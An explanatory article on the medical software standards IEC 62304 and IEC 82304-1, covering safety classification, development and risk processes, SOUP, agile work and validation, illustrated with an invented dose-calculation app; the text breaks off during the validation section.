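# IEC 62304 and IEC 82304-1: what the medical software standards require and how far they address cybersecurity

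## What are IEC 62304 and IEC 82304-1, and which software do they cover?

IEC 62304 and IEC 82304-1 are international standards for software in health care. IEC 62304 (2006) sets out how a manufacturer must plan, build, maintain and correct medical device software, which is software that is itself a medical device or part of one. IEC 82304-1 (2016) covers health software that a manufacturer sells without dedicated hardware, such as a phone app or a program for an ordinary hospital PC. Health software is a wider category that includes any software meant for managing or improving people's health or for delivering care, whether or not the law treats it as a medical device. IEC 82304-1 applies most of IEC 62304 to development and adds requirements for the finished product, including validation and accompanying documents. A common criticism is that neither standard specifies security requirements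 for the networks and devices on which the software runs.

An invented dose-calculation app can illustrate the requirements. A nurse or doctor opens the app on a hospital tablet and picks a patient and a drug. The app reads the patient's weight, age and latest kidney results from the hospital's record system and displays a dose. The manufacturer sells only the software, and the hospital provides the tablets, wireless network and user accounts.

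### Who writes the standards, and which editions are in force

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) brings together national committees to write standards for electrical and electronic technology. Its subcommittee 62A prepared both standards with technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It worked on IEC 62304 with committee 210, which covers quality management for medical devices, and on IEC 82304-1 with committee 215, which covers health informatics. IEC's *Medical device software* (2006) described the subcommittee's remit as "electrical equipment used in medical practice", while the business plan of IEC (2026) describes it as "medical equipment, software, and systems".

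IEC 62304 was developed from ANSI/AAMI SW68, a 2001 American standard from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), the US edition of IEC 62304, lists the changes from SW68. The main addition was the software safety class, a rating of A, B or C that the manufacturer assigns to each software system and that determines which tasks are mandatory. The drafters also dropped the separate documentation and verification processes and moved some of their requirements elsewhere.

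Neither standard is mandatory in itself. IEC describes its publications as having "the form of recommendations for international use" (*Medical device software*, 2015), and it does not certify that anyone conforms to them. AAMI likewise calls its standards voluntary unless regulators or procurement authorities adopt them. However, regulators in large markets accept IEC 62304 as evidence that a manufacturer developed its software properly. A manufacturer that ignored the standard would have to show this some other way, probably with more effort. This was part of the reason for the 2015 amendment, which IEC says was to help manufacturers "who must show compliance to the standard to meet European Directives".

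Regulators also take part in the drafting. When AAMI adopted the amendment, one of the two co-chairs of its software group came from the US Food and Drug Administration, and the members included staff from Medtronic, Boston Scientific and Massachusetts General Hospital. AAMI says that the participation of federal officials does not imply government endorsement.

IEC published IEC 62304 on 9 May 2006, amended it in June 2015, and published IEC 82304-1 on 27 October 2016. The amendment added rules for legacy software, meaning software designed before the current version of the standard existed, and made risk a factor in the safety classification. As of December 2026, the amended 2006 text of IEC 62304 is still in force, and IEC sells it in consolidated form as edition 1.1. IEC 82304-1 is still in its first edition.

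The IEC catalogue lists 2026 as the "stability date" for both IEC 62304 and IEC 82304-1. The committee undertakes to leave the text of a standard unchanged until that date. The standard does not lapse then, but the committee has to reconfirm, amend, replace or withdraw it. A second edition of IEC 62304 is in draft, and the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device manufacturers, reported in July 2026 that it might not appear until 2029.

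IEC sells the full texts and offers only previews for free, so anyone who wants to check a detailed requirement has to buy the standard or rely on someone who has. The preview of IEC 82304-1 stops early in the validation clause, and those of IEC 62304 stop in the definitions, before the requirements begin. One reseller charges €417.45 for IEC's 2006 text of IEC 62304, and another charges €215.94 before tax for IEC's version of IEC 82304-1.

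### Why the standards regulate the work and not only the result

Neither standard includes a final test that can prove a program safe. According to IEC's *Health software* (2016), testing the finished product is "not, by itself, adequate" for that, so the manufacturer's development process needs requirements too. The introduction does not argue this at length, but the dose-calculation app illustrates why.

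Suppose the app handles 200 drugs, weights up to 150 kg in steps of 0.1 kg, 100 ages and 100 kidney values. That makes 200 × 1,500 × 100 × 100, or 3 billion, combinations of inputs. A computer could run through them all in weeks, but somebody would have to work out the right answer to each one independently. Even then, the tests would miss faults outside the arithmetic, such as a weight given in pounds or a kidney result from last year. Tests also tend to follow the written requirements, so if nobody specified what the app should do when the weight is missing, there will probably be no test for that.

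IEC 62304 defines five life-cycle processes, each made up of activities and tasks: development, maintenance, risk management, configuration management and problem resolution. Configuration management tracks exactly which versions of which parts make up each release. IEC considers maintenance as important as development because many incidents in the field arise from service or maintenance, including inappropriate updates and upgrades.

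The manufacturer largely decides how to carry out the tasks. The standard does not prescribe a life-cycle model, a division of labour within the company or a document format, so a team that ships every two weeks can comply as well as one that works through a single long sequence. An assessor judges compliance by inspecting the documentation and assessing the processes, activities and tasks required for the software's safety class. Where a requirement includes the words "as appropriate", the manufacturer must either do the task or record a justification for omitting it.

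One weakness of a process standard is that a manufacturer can do every task badly and still hold a full set of documents. Such a standard is based on the assumption that careful work makes dangerous faults rarer, and that an outsider can see from the records how careful the work was.

### Which software falls under which standard

IEC 62304 applies to the development and maintenance of software that is a medical device or an embedded or integral part of one. It applies whether the software is stored on a hard disk or a memory chip, or delivered over a network. The standard does not cover validation and final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software. For these steps, the 2015 text refers manufacturers of stand-alone software to IEC 82304-1.

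IEC 82304-1 applies to health software, including mobile apps, that runs on general computing platforms and reaches the market without dedicated hardware. It covers the product's whole life, from design to disposal. It excludes software intended to become part of specific health hardware, such as medical electrical equipment, laboratory diagnostic equipment or implants, which have their own standards. For the software life cycle, it adopts the IEC 62304 clauses on the five processes, risk management and safety classification, replacing "medical device software" with "health software". It does not adopt the clauses on quality management and legacy software.

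Four products show how the scopes fall out.

| Product | IEC 62304 | IEC 82304-1 | A medical device in law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware in an infusion pump | Applies directly | Does not apply: the software is part of medical hardware | Yes, as part of the pump |
| Program that looks for tumours on scans, sold for ordinary workstations | Applies directly | Applies | Normally, because its purpose is diagnosis |
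| Dose-calculation app | Applies directly if the app is a medical device | Applies | Probably, because its output guides treatment |
| Hospital information system for records, orders and beds | Applies mostly by way of IEC 82304-1 | Applies | Often not, though a module within it may be |

Small changes in how a product is sold can change which standards cover it. If the maker of a scanner builds the tumour program into the machine, IEC 82304-1 no longer applies, but IEC 62304 still does. IEC 62304 does not itself cover the hospital information system, but a manufacturer that claims compliance with IEC 82304-1 must still follow most of IEC 62304 or show that another method gives equivalent results.

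IEC acknowledges that the boundary of "health software" is vague. The World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, a definition that could cover dating software and games. IEC wanted to exclude these but had no precise alternative, so it settled for software that contributes to the health of individuals, as shown by measurable health parameters or clinical expertise.

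The last column of the table covers a separate question from the middle two. Under IEC 82304-1, national legislation determines whether a product has to meet regulatory requirements. IEC 62304 defines a medical device by the purpose the manufacturer intends, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, but national definitions can differ, according to a note in IEC's 2006 text.

In the European Union, manufacturers can consult the *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which is made up of member-state representatives. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of EU law. So the dose-calculation app could count as a medical device in one country and not in another, but IEC 82304-1 would cover it in both.

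A note to the definition of health software in IEC 82304-1 expressly includes software that is a medical device. The Johner Institute describes the standard's aim more narrowly, as addressing health software that is neither a medical device nor part of one.

### Safety, security and the other basic terms

In both standards, safety means freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safe product may still carry some risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Software usually causes harm indirectly. If the dose-calculation app shows ten times the right dose and a nurse draws it up, the patient is in a hazardous situation, but is harmed only if nobody notices the error before the injection.

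Security, used here interchangeably with cybersecurity, is the protection of software and data against unauthorised access, change or disruption. The standards define it as protecting information so that unauthorised people or systems cannot read or modify it and authorised ones can still access it. An attacker who alters patients' weights in the record system breaches security and may also cause a wrong dose, so one event can be a failure of both security and safety. In a note, IEC 82304-1 includes a breach of security among the potential sources of harm.

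Verification is evidence that specified requirements have been met, while validation is evidence that the finished product meets the needs of its intended use. If the specification for the app calls for 15 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, a test confirming that the app shows 300 mg for a 20 kg child is verification. But if the correct dose is 10 mg per kilogram, the app passes verification and is still dangerous. Validation should catch that error, along with practical problems such as a patient list on which nurses keep tapping the wrong name.

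SOUP, or "software of unknown provenance", is a component that was not developed for the medical device or that lacks adequate records of its development. Nearly every modern program contains some. An open-source library that decodes messages from the hospital's record system would be SOUP in the dose-calculation app, regardless of its quality, because it was not written for a medical device.

### ISO 14971 and ISO 13485

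IEC 62304 relies on two other standards. One is ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices and requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, reduce those that are unacceptable and monitor them afterwards. IEC 62304 makes ISO 14971 mandatory by reference and adds only software-specific requirements, chiefly to identify how software could contribute to a hazardous situation. IEC 82304-1 is more lenient in that its initial risk assessment need not follow ISO 14971 in full. IEC also accepts that a manufacturer may be unable to follow every step for components such as legacy software or parts from outside health care. In such cases, the manufacturer must consider the remaining risks and control any that are unacceptable.

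ISO 13485 covers quality management for medical device companies: who is responsible for what, which procedures staff follow, what records they keep and how the company corrects its mistakes. IEC 62304 assumes that a manufacturer develops and maintains its software within a quality management system, and ISO 13485 is the usual model for one. A small firm can start without a certificate, and an annex to IEC 62304 has a checklist for such firms.

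## What does IEC 62304 require when software is designed and built?

IEC 62304 requires more work for software that could do more harm, so the manufacturer needs to assign the safety class early. Until it does, the requirements for class C, the strictest of the three classes, apply.

### How a manufacturer assigns class A, B or C

Since the 2015 amendment, classification has come down to three questions:

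1. Can the software contribute to a hazardous situation? If it cannot, it is class A.
2. Is the risk unacceptable even with the controls outside the software? If the risk is acceptable, the software is class A.
3. How severe is the possible harm? Death or serious injury puts the software in class C, and any lesser injury puts it in class B.

The manufacturer has to consider the worst case, for staff and bystanders as well as patients. An injury is serious if it threatens life, permanently impairs the body, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent impairment.

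IEC's examples of controls outside the software are hardware, an independent software system and health care procedures. A manufacturer whose software is initially class B or C can add such controls, or rearrange the system around the software, and then classify again. Controls inside the software do not count at this step. If the dose-calculation app is built not to show any dose above a fixed maximum, patients are safer, but a fault in the app could disable both the calculation and the limit. The Johner Institute likewise does not accept a lower class on the grounds that one component monitors another in the same software system.

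The 2006 text was stricter because it based the class on severity and allowed only a hardware control to lower it, from C to B or from B to A. Some online explanations still leave out external controls. Greenlight Guru's vendor guide, *IEC 62304 software safety classes*, advises manufacturers to do the analysis "before risk control measures are applied", which contradicts the amended text.

IEC 62304 does not specify which risks are acceptable. It refers manufacturers to ISO 14971, under which a company's own management sets the policy on acceptable risk, so two companies could put the same product in different safety classes. Under the amended rule, a control outside the software could make even a risk of death acceptable by making death unlikely enough. *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices* (Puder, Henle and Sax, 2023) states that any risk that could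 result in serious injury is unacceptable, but the amended rule contains no such statement.

The Johner Institute objects that classes B and C make little sense as IEC defines them, because a manufacturer generally may not sell a product with unacceptable risks. The wording is clumsy, but the rule works if "unacceptable" describes the provisional risk, before counting the software's own safeguards and the care taken in building it. The manufacturer must still reduce the final risk to an acceptable level before release.

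### Why the manufacturer must assume that the software fails

When choosing the software safety class, the manufacturer must set the probability of a software failure to 1. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for pumps by running a thousand of them until the bearings wear out, but a programming fault is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the triggering inputs occur. According to an annex to IEC 62304, there is no consensus on how to estimate the probability of such a failure. The rule also stops manufacturers from avoiding class C by claiming that their software rarely fails.

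Setting the probability of software failure to 1 is an assumption, not a prediction, and it does not make harm certain. In ISO 14971, the probability of harm is P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. P1 still depends on the other events in the chain, such as a nurse failing to notice the wrong dose. IEC lets manufacturers use the probabilities of those events if they can estimate them. Otherwise, they have to judge the risk by the nature of the harm.

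*An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications*, a guide by the training company Medical Device HQ, gives an example in which software recommends one of five drugs and 1% of patients are allergic to drug A. If a failure makes the software pick at random, the probability that a patient is allergic to drug A and gets it is 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2%. If a failure makes the software always pick drug A, the probability is 1%. The guide suggests assuming the second case, to be safe.

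The Johner Institute says the assumption does not apply beyond classification, and quotes Georg Heidenreich of the German standards committee, who followed the drafting, saying the same. It argues that manufacturers may use realistic estimates in the rest of the risk analysis, because otherwise hardly any stand-alone program would have an acceptable risk. For new software that a team has developed properly and tested with nearly complete code coverage, it suggests an estimate of at most 1 failure in 100 uses.

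The annex is hard to reconcile with the institute's reading. It deals with classification, but it rules out using the probability of software failure "in estimating the risk for the hazardous situation", with no mention of the choice of class. The reading is still defensible, because an annex is guidance, not a requirement. But 1 in 100 is a rule of thumb, and a manufacturer whose safety argument depends on it is likely to have trouble with the auditor.

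### The app with and without a pharmacist's check

If the hospital has no check between the app and the patient, the app is class C. The manufacturer must assume that the app shows a wrong dose, and for some of the 200 drugs, a large overdose can stop a patient's breathing. Nurses would catch some of these errors, but they use the app because the calculation is difficult, so the manufacturer can hardly rely on them to do so.

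Now suppose that a pharmacist works out every dose independently, from the record system and a printed dosing table, and releases the drug only if the result is within 10% of the app's. Suppose also that hospital studies show larger errors get past the pharmacists so rarely that the risk is acceptable under the manufacturer's criteria. Errors below 10% still get through, but at worst they make a patient sick for a day. The app is class B if the manufacturer considers that remaining risk unacceptable, and class A if it considers it acceptable. Under the 2006 text the app would have stayed in class C, because only hardware risk controls could lower the class.

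The check has to be very reliable, because the manufacturer must assume that every dose is wrong. If pharmacists miss 1 large error in 100, and 1 in 10 of the missed errors seriously injures a patient, there would be one serious injury per 1,000 doses (1 × 0.01 × 0.1). No manufacturer could accept that, so the app would remain in class C. The check also has to be independent, because a pharmacist who reads the weight off the tablet and repeats the calculation will not notice that the app imported the weight in pounds.

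The Johner Institute accepts a user's check as an external control, but says the manufacturer must verify that the check works, usually with usability tests. In an earlier article, the institute wrote that the external approach "does not work for standalone software", which is hard to reconcile with IEC's mention of health care procedures.

A larger problem is that the manufacturer does not run the pharmacy. A hospital with no pharmacist on duty at night would use the app without the control that justified a lower class, so a prudent manufacturer would keep the app in class C.

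### From the plan to the release

Clause 5 sets out the development work in eight parts. Clauses 7 and 8, on risk and configuration management, apply alongside it. The table condenses IEC's summary of which requirements apply to each class.

| Clause | Output for all classes | Added for classes B and C | Added for class C only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Planning | Development plan | Integration plan, control of development tools, procedure for common defects | Standards, methods and tools |
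| 5.2 Requirements | Verified software requirements | Risk controls among the requirements | – |
| 5.3 Architecture | – | Verified architecture, requirements for SOUP | Segregation of software items |
| 5.4 Detailed design | – | Division into software units | Verified design of each unit and interface |
| 5.5 Unit implementation | Code | Verification of each unit | Extra acceptance criteria |
| 5.6 Integration | – | Integration tests and records | – |
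| 5.7 System testing | Tests of all requirements, with records | – | – |
| 5.8 Release | Completed verification, list of known faults, archived version | Evaluation of known faults, record of how the team built the release | – |
| 7 Risk management | Safety analysis of changes | Causes, controls and their verification | – |
| 8 Configuration management | Identified versions, including SOUP, and change control | – | – |

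Class A software is only partly exempt from the standard. The Johner Institute describes the documentation for this class as requirements and release, plus system tests since 2015. IEC's table also lists planning, configuration management, maintenance and problem resolution as mandatory.

**Planning (5.1).** The development plan sets out the life-cycle model, the deliverables, and when and by what criteria the team will verify each one. It also covers changes, problems and the risks from SOUP. The manufacturer must update it as the work proceeds. For classes B and C, the 2015 amendment added a procedure for defects typical of the chosen programming technology. In JavaScript, for example, an empty ("null") value multiplied by 15 gives 0, so if the app were written in it, a missing weight could produce a dose of 0 mg instead of an error message. The developers would need evidence that such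 defects do not contribute to an unacceptable risk.

**Requirements (5.2).** The requirements have to cover functions, performance, inputs and outputs, interfaces, databases, networks and security, among other things. They must be precise enough to test. For example, "The app uses recent kidney results" is too vague, and the manufacturer could instead write "If the latest kidney result is more than 48 hours old, the app shows no dose and asks for a new result." One of IEC's examples of a network requirement is how the software handles an unavailable service, so the manufacturer also has to decide what the app does when the hospital's wireless network drops out. When a product consists only of software, the software and system requirements may be identical.

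**Architecture (5.3).** For classes B and C, the manufacturer divides the software into parts, called software items, and defines the interfaces between them. The app might have one item that exchanges data with the record system, one that checks the data, one that calculates the result and one that displays it. Each item inherits the class of the whole unless the manufacturer can explain how it is segregated from the others. IEC gives the example of running items on different processors that share no resources, though other means can be effective.

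The app's help pages share the tablet's memory and processor with the dose calculation, so a fault in them could freeze the app or corrupt the dose. To put the help pages in class A, the manufacturer would have to show that the design prevents this. The Johner Institute recommends basing such arguments on weak coupling, meaning that one component calls or depends on another as little as possible. A convincing argument lowers the class of that part only, because the system keeps the class of its highest-rated item.

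**Detailed design (5.4).** The manufacturer keeps dividing the items until it reaches software units, which it does not divide further. In class C it must also document each unit in enough detail for a programmer to implement it correctly. For the dose calculation, this would include the formula for each drug, the permitted ranges and the rounding rule. If a newborn needs 0.14 mg and the app rounds to one decimal place, the baby gets 0.1 mg, which is 29% too little.

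**Unit implementation (5.5).** The manufacturer must write the code for software of every class. For classes B and C, it must also set acceptance criteria and verify that the units meet them. *Documents package for IEC 62304 Safety Class C*, from the software contractor ScienceSoft, lists three typical criteria: the code meets the requirements, matches the interface design and follows the coding standard. Class C adds criteria for technical points such as the initialisation of variables. Unit tests are the usual way to verify the units, but the standard does not require them, and a documented code review can suffice for some criteria.

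**Integration (5.6).** The team first checks, usually by inspection, that it has put the units together according to the plan. Then it tests whether they work together. ScienceSoft includes abnormal conditions and foreseeable misuse in these tests. For the app, a simulated record system could send a weight in pounds, stop mid-message, or return two patients with the same name. The manufacturer may combine integration testing with system testing.

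**System testing (5.7).** The manufacturer must test or otherwise verify every software requirement. The records must allow someone else to repeat the test, so they include the expected and actual results, the software version, the hardware and software configuration, the test tools, the date and the tester's identity. The 2006 text exempted class A software from system testing, but the 2015 amendment ended the exemption.

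**Release (5.8).** Before release, the manufacturer must finish all verification and evaluate the results. It may release software with known faults, but must list them and, for classes B and C, evaluate them. It must also archive the released version and make sure the software reaches the customer intact. The app would then still need validation.

### Risk controls, versions and SOUP

Clause 7 requires the manufacturer of class B or C software to identify which software items could contribute to a hazardous situation, and how. For each case, the manufacturer must define a risk control, which may be in the software, the hardware, the working environment or the user instructions. A software control becomes a software requirement, and the item that implements it is classed according to the risk being controlled. For example, a check that blocks fatal doses is class C even if it is only ten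 lines long.

The manufacturer must also consider whether a control could create a new hazardous situation. The 48-hour rule prevents doses based on outdated kidney results. But if a patient arrives with a severe infection and the laboratory needs two hours for a new result, the rule delays the antibiotic. The manufacturer might let a doctor override the rule after a warning, and would then have to analyse the risk of careless overrides.

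Clause 8 requires configuration management for all classes. The manufacturer gives each controlled item and version a unique identifier, changes items only in response to an approved request, and records which problem report led to which change. Release 2.3 of the app might consist of program code 2.3.0, dosing table 14 and version 4.2.1 of the library that decodes messages from the record system. If a hospital reports a wrong dose, the manufacturer can recreate that combination to look for the fault. Without these records, it might test a newer dosing table and miss the fault.

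The manufacturer did not write the message library and cannot repeat its development, so the standard requires other controls. For classes B and C, the manufacturer specifies what the library must do and how well, and what hardware and software it needs. MedDeviceGuide, an online guide for manufacturers, notes that this specification is not a general description of the component. The library may support hundreds of message types, but the app needs it only to read laboratory results and weights, keep the units of measurement and report a damaged message instead of guessing its content. The team can therefore limit its testing of the library to those functions.

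The manufacturer must also check the supplier's published list of known faults if a failure of the library could contribute to a hazardous situation. Whatever the software's safety class, the manufacturer must record the component's name, maker and version. Since 2015, a note to the definition of SOUP has barred manufacturers from declaring a complete medical device software system to be SOUP.

### Tracing a requirement to its test

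Traceability means that someone can follow the links from one product of the development work to another. The development plan has to cover the links between system requirements, software requirements, system tests and the risk controls implemented in software. For the 48-hour rule, the chain could look like this:

| Record | Entry for the app |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situation H-04 | Patient receives a dose based on outdated kidney function |
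| Risk control RC-09 | App withholds the dose if the result is too old |
| Software requirement REQ-17 | No dose if the latest kidney result is more than 48 hours old |
| Software unit | Function that compares the time of the result with the current time |
| System test T-17 | Results aged 47 h 59 min, 48 h 00 min and 48 h 01 min, and no result at all |
| Test result | Passed, version 2.3.0, with date and tester |

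An auditor can follow the links from the top to check how the manufacturer knows that the control works. If someone proposes a limit of 72 hours, a developer can start at the other end and find which test to change and which hazardous situation to reconsider.

Traceability makes it easy to find requirements without tests, but even a complete chain does little to reveal missing requirements. For example, if the tablet's clock is a day slow, a result from 60 hours ago looks 36 hours old, and the app shows a dose. Test T-17 would not reveal this unless someone had thought about the clock.

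### How agile teams work with the standard

IEC confirms in a note to the planning clause that teams can overlap activities and carry them out iteratively. Teams can also arrange the documents as they like. OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents* shows how one set of templates divides the requirements among documents, which users can rename. According to Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*, a reliable ticketing system might be enough to link a unit's design to its tests.

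IEC 62304 also gives manufacturers considerable freedom over methods. It sets no minimum for test coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. A manufacturer could comply with 80% coverage, or with 50%, if it could defend its test strategy to an assessor. Using data from a study of hundreds of open-source Java projects by Gopinath and colleagues, the Johner Institute estimates that tests covering 80% of the statements would find about 70% of the defects. The study used artificial defects, so the figure for real ones may differ.

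Agile teams build software in short cycles and revise the requirements as they learn. RespiraWorks' *Software Development Plan*, for an open-source ventilator, cites clause 5.1.1 and describes a "sequence of builds" in which the team defines some requirements at the start and refines them with each build. Innolitics' *Software Plan*, a template, has almost the same passage. Both are for teams of a project lead and one to eight developers. So agile plans exist even for life-supporting medical software, but a plan doesn't show how well the work went.

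In a two-week cycle, the team could add one drug to the app. It would write the requirements, update the risk analysis, design and code the change, and run the tests. It would have to complete the verification records before sending the result to hospitals.

Clause 5.8.1 is the main limit on continuous delivery, in which automated tools build and test each change and can release it within minutes. DevOps joins development and operations through this kind of automation. In their review of its use, *DevOps in an ISO 13485 Regulated Environment*, Lie, Sánchez-Gordón and Colomo-Palacios (2020) point out that under the clause no feature can be released until all activities are complete. They also discuss an earlier survey by Laukkarinen and colleagues, which concluded that teams could use continuous delivery internally and produce the documents for regulatory inspection.

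There is little evidence on how well this works. Lie and colleagues collected 1,120 sources and kept 26, many of them industry publications such as blog posts and white papers. None explicitly showed a company using DevOps within an approved quality management system. Laukkarinen and colleagues thought agile methods might let more errors into the product but allow faster recovery. Lie and colleagues found reports that DevOps suits high-quality software even better than traditional methods. With so few measured cases, neither view has much support. The review by Lie and colleagues ended in March 2020, and practice has probably changed since then.

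AI may reduce the cost of the paperwork. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Agile V*, had AI agents write requirements, code, tests and audit records for a small electronics test system, with a human approving the scope and the release. The agent that wrote the tests was given only the requirements, not the code. Two cycles of 6 human prompts each produced about 500 lines of code, 8 requirements and 54 passing tests. Koch and Wellbrock estimate that this cost between a tenth and a fiftieth of conventional development, but they compared it with a cost model, not a real team.

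The system was not a medical device, and no auditor assessed the records. Still, if records take almost no effort to produce, one of the main reasons to release medical software infrequently becomes weaker. The quality of the tests would then matter more. In the first cycle, the system met all its requirements even though the tests did not check how it handled invalid input. The second cycle added such tests, and a reviewing agent found ten problems, six of them major, which the agents then fixed.

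### Criticisms of the requirements clause and the "software unit"

The Johner Institute calls IEC 62304 its favourite standard but has also published a long list of its faults. It mainly criticises the list of topics in clause 5.2, which it says mixes up categories. It argues that interfaces to other systems are also inputs and outputs, and that databases usually belong to the architecture because they are part of the solution, not the problem. It also says that regulations are external demands, which manufacturers should translate into specific requirements instead of copying them into the specification.

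The institute says that manufacturers often use the list as a table of contents and end up with specifications that developers cannot work from. It reports that some large companies write one version for auditors and another for developers. That would defeat the document's purpose, since the auditor would be assessing a version that the developers did not use.

In 2015, IEC added a note that the categories can overlap, and a manufacturer is free to organise the requirements around a nurse's tasks and use IEC's list only to check for gaps. For the app, the list could lead the manufacturer to ask about lost network connections, which a discussion of nurses' tasks might miss. Manufacturers can avoid much of the damage this way, although the confusion between requirements and design remains.

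The term "software unit" can also cause confusion. Most programmers use "unit" to mean a single function or class, small enough for a quick automated test. In IEC 62304, it means any part that the manufacturer chooses not to divide further, which could be one function or 20,000 lines of code. The institute also asks how anyone can produce a detailed design for a unit, since an undivided part has no design if design means dividing something into parts and describing their interfaces.

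The amended clause uses "design" in a different sense. It asks for enough detail to allow correct implementation, which a formula with a rounding rule provides without dividing anything. The more serious weakness is that manufacturers can choose the size of a unit. IEC notes that some software systems "are not divided further", so a manufacturer could declare the whole app to be one unit and have nothing to integrate. This would save little work in class C, because the detailed design would then have to describe the whole app, but in class B, which requires no detailed design, it could hide a lot of complexity from an assessor.

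The institute also argues that a plan written before the requirements and the architecture can hardly name the right tools, and that the process diagram suggests a fixed sequence. The standard allows iteration and requires the plan to be updated, which answers this in principle, but a small firm that reads the clauses from top to bottom may well take their order as the required order of work. The institute also finds the acceptance criteria for units out of date, since programming languages have changed. The procedure for common defects helps here because it depends on the technology the team uses.

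The institute makes a more radical criticism of the safety classes in its article on them, arguing that leaving out unit tests or a detailed design is unprofessional in any class, and that teams can spend more time debating the class than a lower one would save. It describes IEC 62304 as "the lower limit of non-professionalism" and advises manufacturers to develop all software properly, which in its view automatically meets the requirements of class C.

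This is good advice for the dose-calculation app, but less convincing for a program that prints labels for linen bags. Its developers may well test every function, but the classes also determine which records they have to write, approve and keep. Writing and verifying a design document for every unit of such a program would not make anyone safer. The planned second edition would still make the effort depend on the risk, but with two levels instead of three classes.

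## What does IEC 82304-1 add, and how is a software product validated?

IEC 62304 does not cover validation or final release, so a manufacturer that has met all its requirements has verified the software but must still validate the product. The Johner Institute thinks the drafters mainly had embedded software in mind. The program in an infusion pump, for example, can only be validated as part of the whole pump, so standards for the equipment could cover validation. Those standards did not cover software sold without hardware. Validation of software in medical electrical equipment now falls under IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for such equipment, and validation of software-only products falls under IEC 82304-1, according to *Software as a Medical Device*, a guide from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

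Verified software can still fail its users if the specification is wrong or incomplete. The Johner Institute gives the example of a defibrillator that delivers the specified 3,000 volts to a patient whose heart does not restart. Conversely, a faulty unit may deliver only 200 volts, and the heart starts beating. Validation results also depend on who uses the product and where. A defibrillator that works well for professionals in an operating theatre may be useless to a passer-by on a wet street at night.

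### Clause 4: from the intended use to the system requirements

China's draft national version of IEC 82304-1, *健康软件 第 1 部分* ("Health software, part 1"), keeps all the requirements and changes only references to other standards. Under Clause 4, the manufacturer first defines the intended use, including the expected users and operating environment, then identifies hazards, estimates the risks and decides which ones need controls. If users can configure the product or connect it to other products, the assessment has to cover that too. For the dose-calculation app, it would include the link to the record system and any settings that a hospital can change.

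The use requirements come next. They state what the product must achieve for the people who use and run it, but leave the technical solution open. In the standard's example, emergency room staff must be able to read the display from 3 metres away, whereas the font size belongs in the system requirements. Use requirements also cover privacy and security, the accompanying documents, legal obligations, and interference from other software on the same hardware. For example, if the hospital's tablets also run a video-call program, the manufacturer has to consider whether a call could slow down the app.

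Other use requirements concern support. The manufacturer has to plan how customers will update the product without losing data, return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong, and delete or transfer their data when they stop using the product. These needs are easy to overlook in a specification based only on what nurses do.

The system requirements turn the use requirements into a description of the product. Where relevant, they cover languages, connections to other systems, the user interface, risk controls, and the hardware and software that the product needs to perform properly under the expected load. The manufacturer must check that these requirements are consistent, unambiguous, testable and individually identifiable. Under clause 5, they become the first input to the IEC 62304 processes.

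For the app, one chain of requirements could look like this:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Use requirement UR-03 | A ward nurse can use the app to prepare the correct dose of an injected drug, by day or night, without a colleague's help |
| System requirement SYS-11 | The product shows the dose in milligrams within 2 seconds on any supported tablet |
| Software requirement REQ-31 | The app rounds doses of 10 mg or more to the nearest milligram and displays them with the unit "mg" |

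The system requirement SYS-11 is clear and easy to test, but it covers less than the use requirement UR-03, because it concerns only a number on a screen and not the drug in the syringe. The standard requires the system requirements to satisfy the use requirements, so a careful reviewer might notice the difference, though one who thinks of the app as a calculator probably would not.

### Clause 6: the validation plan and the people who carry it out

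The validation plan must address every use requirement. The manufacturer uses it to set the scope, methods and acceptance criteria, list the equipment and services needed, and specify the qualifications of the people who will carry out the validation. Those people must finish any training before validation starts. The plan must also identify constraints, such as cost, time, contracts or a shortage of qualified people. For example, the app's manufacturer might have only two nights in a hospital's training ward, and it cannot let nurses give experimental doses to real children.

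*健康软件 第 1 部分* permits validation by testing, inspection, analysis, comparison with similar products, demonstration, simulation, peer review and certification. For example, the manufacturer might have a hospital technician demonstrate a return to the previous version, and have pharmacists review the dosing formulas against the clinical literature.

The manufacturer must give the validation team a suitable degree of independence from the design team. An annex explains that this avoids conflicts of interest and prevents the designers' assumptions from limiting what the team examines. The manufacturer can use different people, a different line of management or a different organisation, but the standard does not specify which of these a given product needs.

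IEC 60601-1 is stricter on this point. PMDA's *ヘルスソフトウェアの製品安全規格 JIS T 82304-1について*, a presentation by Japan's medical device regulator, compares the two standards. Under IEC 60601-1, the person with overall responsibility for validation must be independent of the design team, and no designer may have final responsibility for validating their own design. The manufacturer must also record all professional relationships between members of the validation and design teams. IEC 82304-1 has more detailed rules for the plan and the report but none of these safeguards. A small company could probably comply with IEC 82304-1 by choosing a tester who had not designed the app, even if both people reported to the same manager.

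### A verification test and a validation test that disagree

The team validates the software in its intended operating environment, under real or simulated conditions of use. Development of the parts being validated should normally be complete. For the app, the manufacturer could use a training ward with the hospital's own tablets and wireless network, and a copy of the record system filled with invented patients.

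Suppose a drug comes in vials of two strengths, 50 mg and 100 mg per millilitre. A child weighs 20 kg and needs 15 mg per kilogram, or 300 mg. The two tests could be as follows:

| | Verification test T-31 | Validation test V-03 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | SYS-11 and REQ-31 | UR-03 |
| Method | A tester selects the child and the drug on each supported tablet | Twenty ward nurses each prepare the dose on a simulated night shift, with both strengths on the shelf |
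| Pass if | "300 mg" appears within 2 seconds | Every syringe contains between 270 and 330 mg |
| Result | Passed | Failed: three syringes contain 600 mg |

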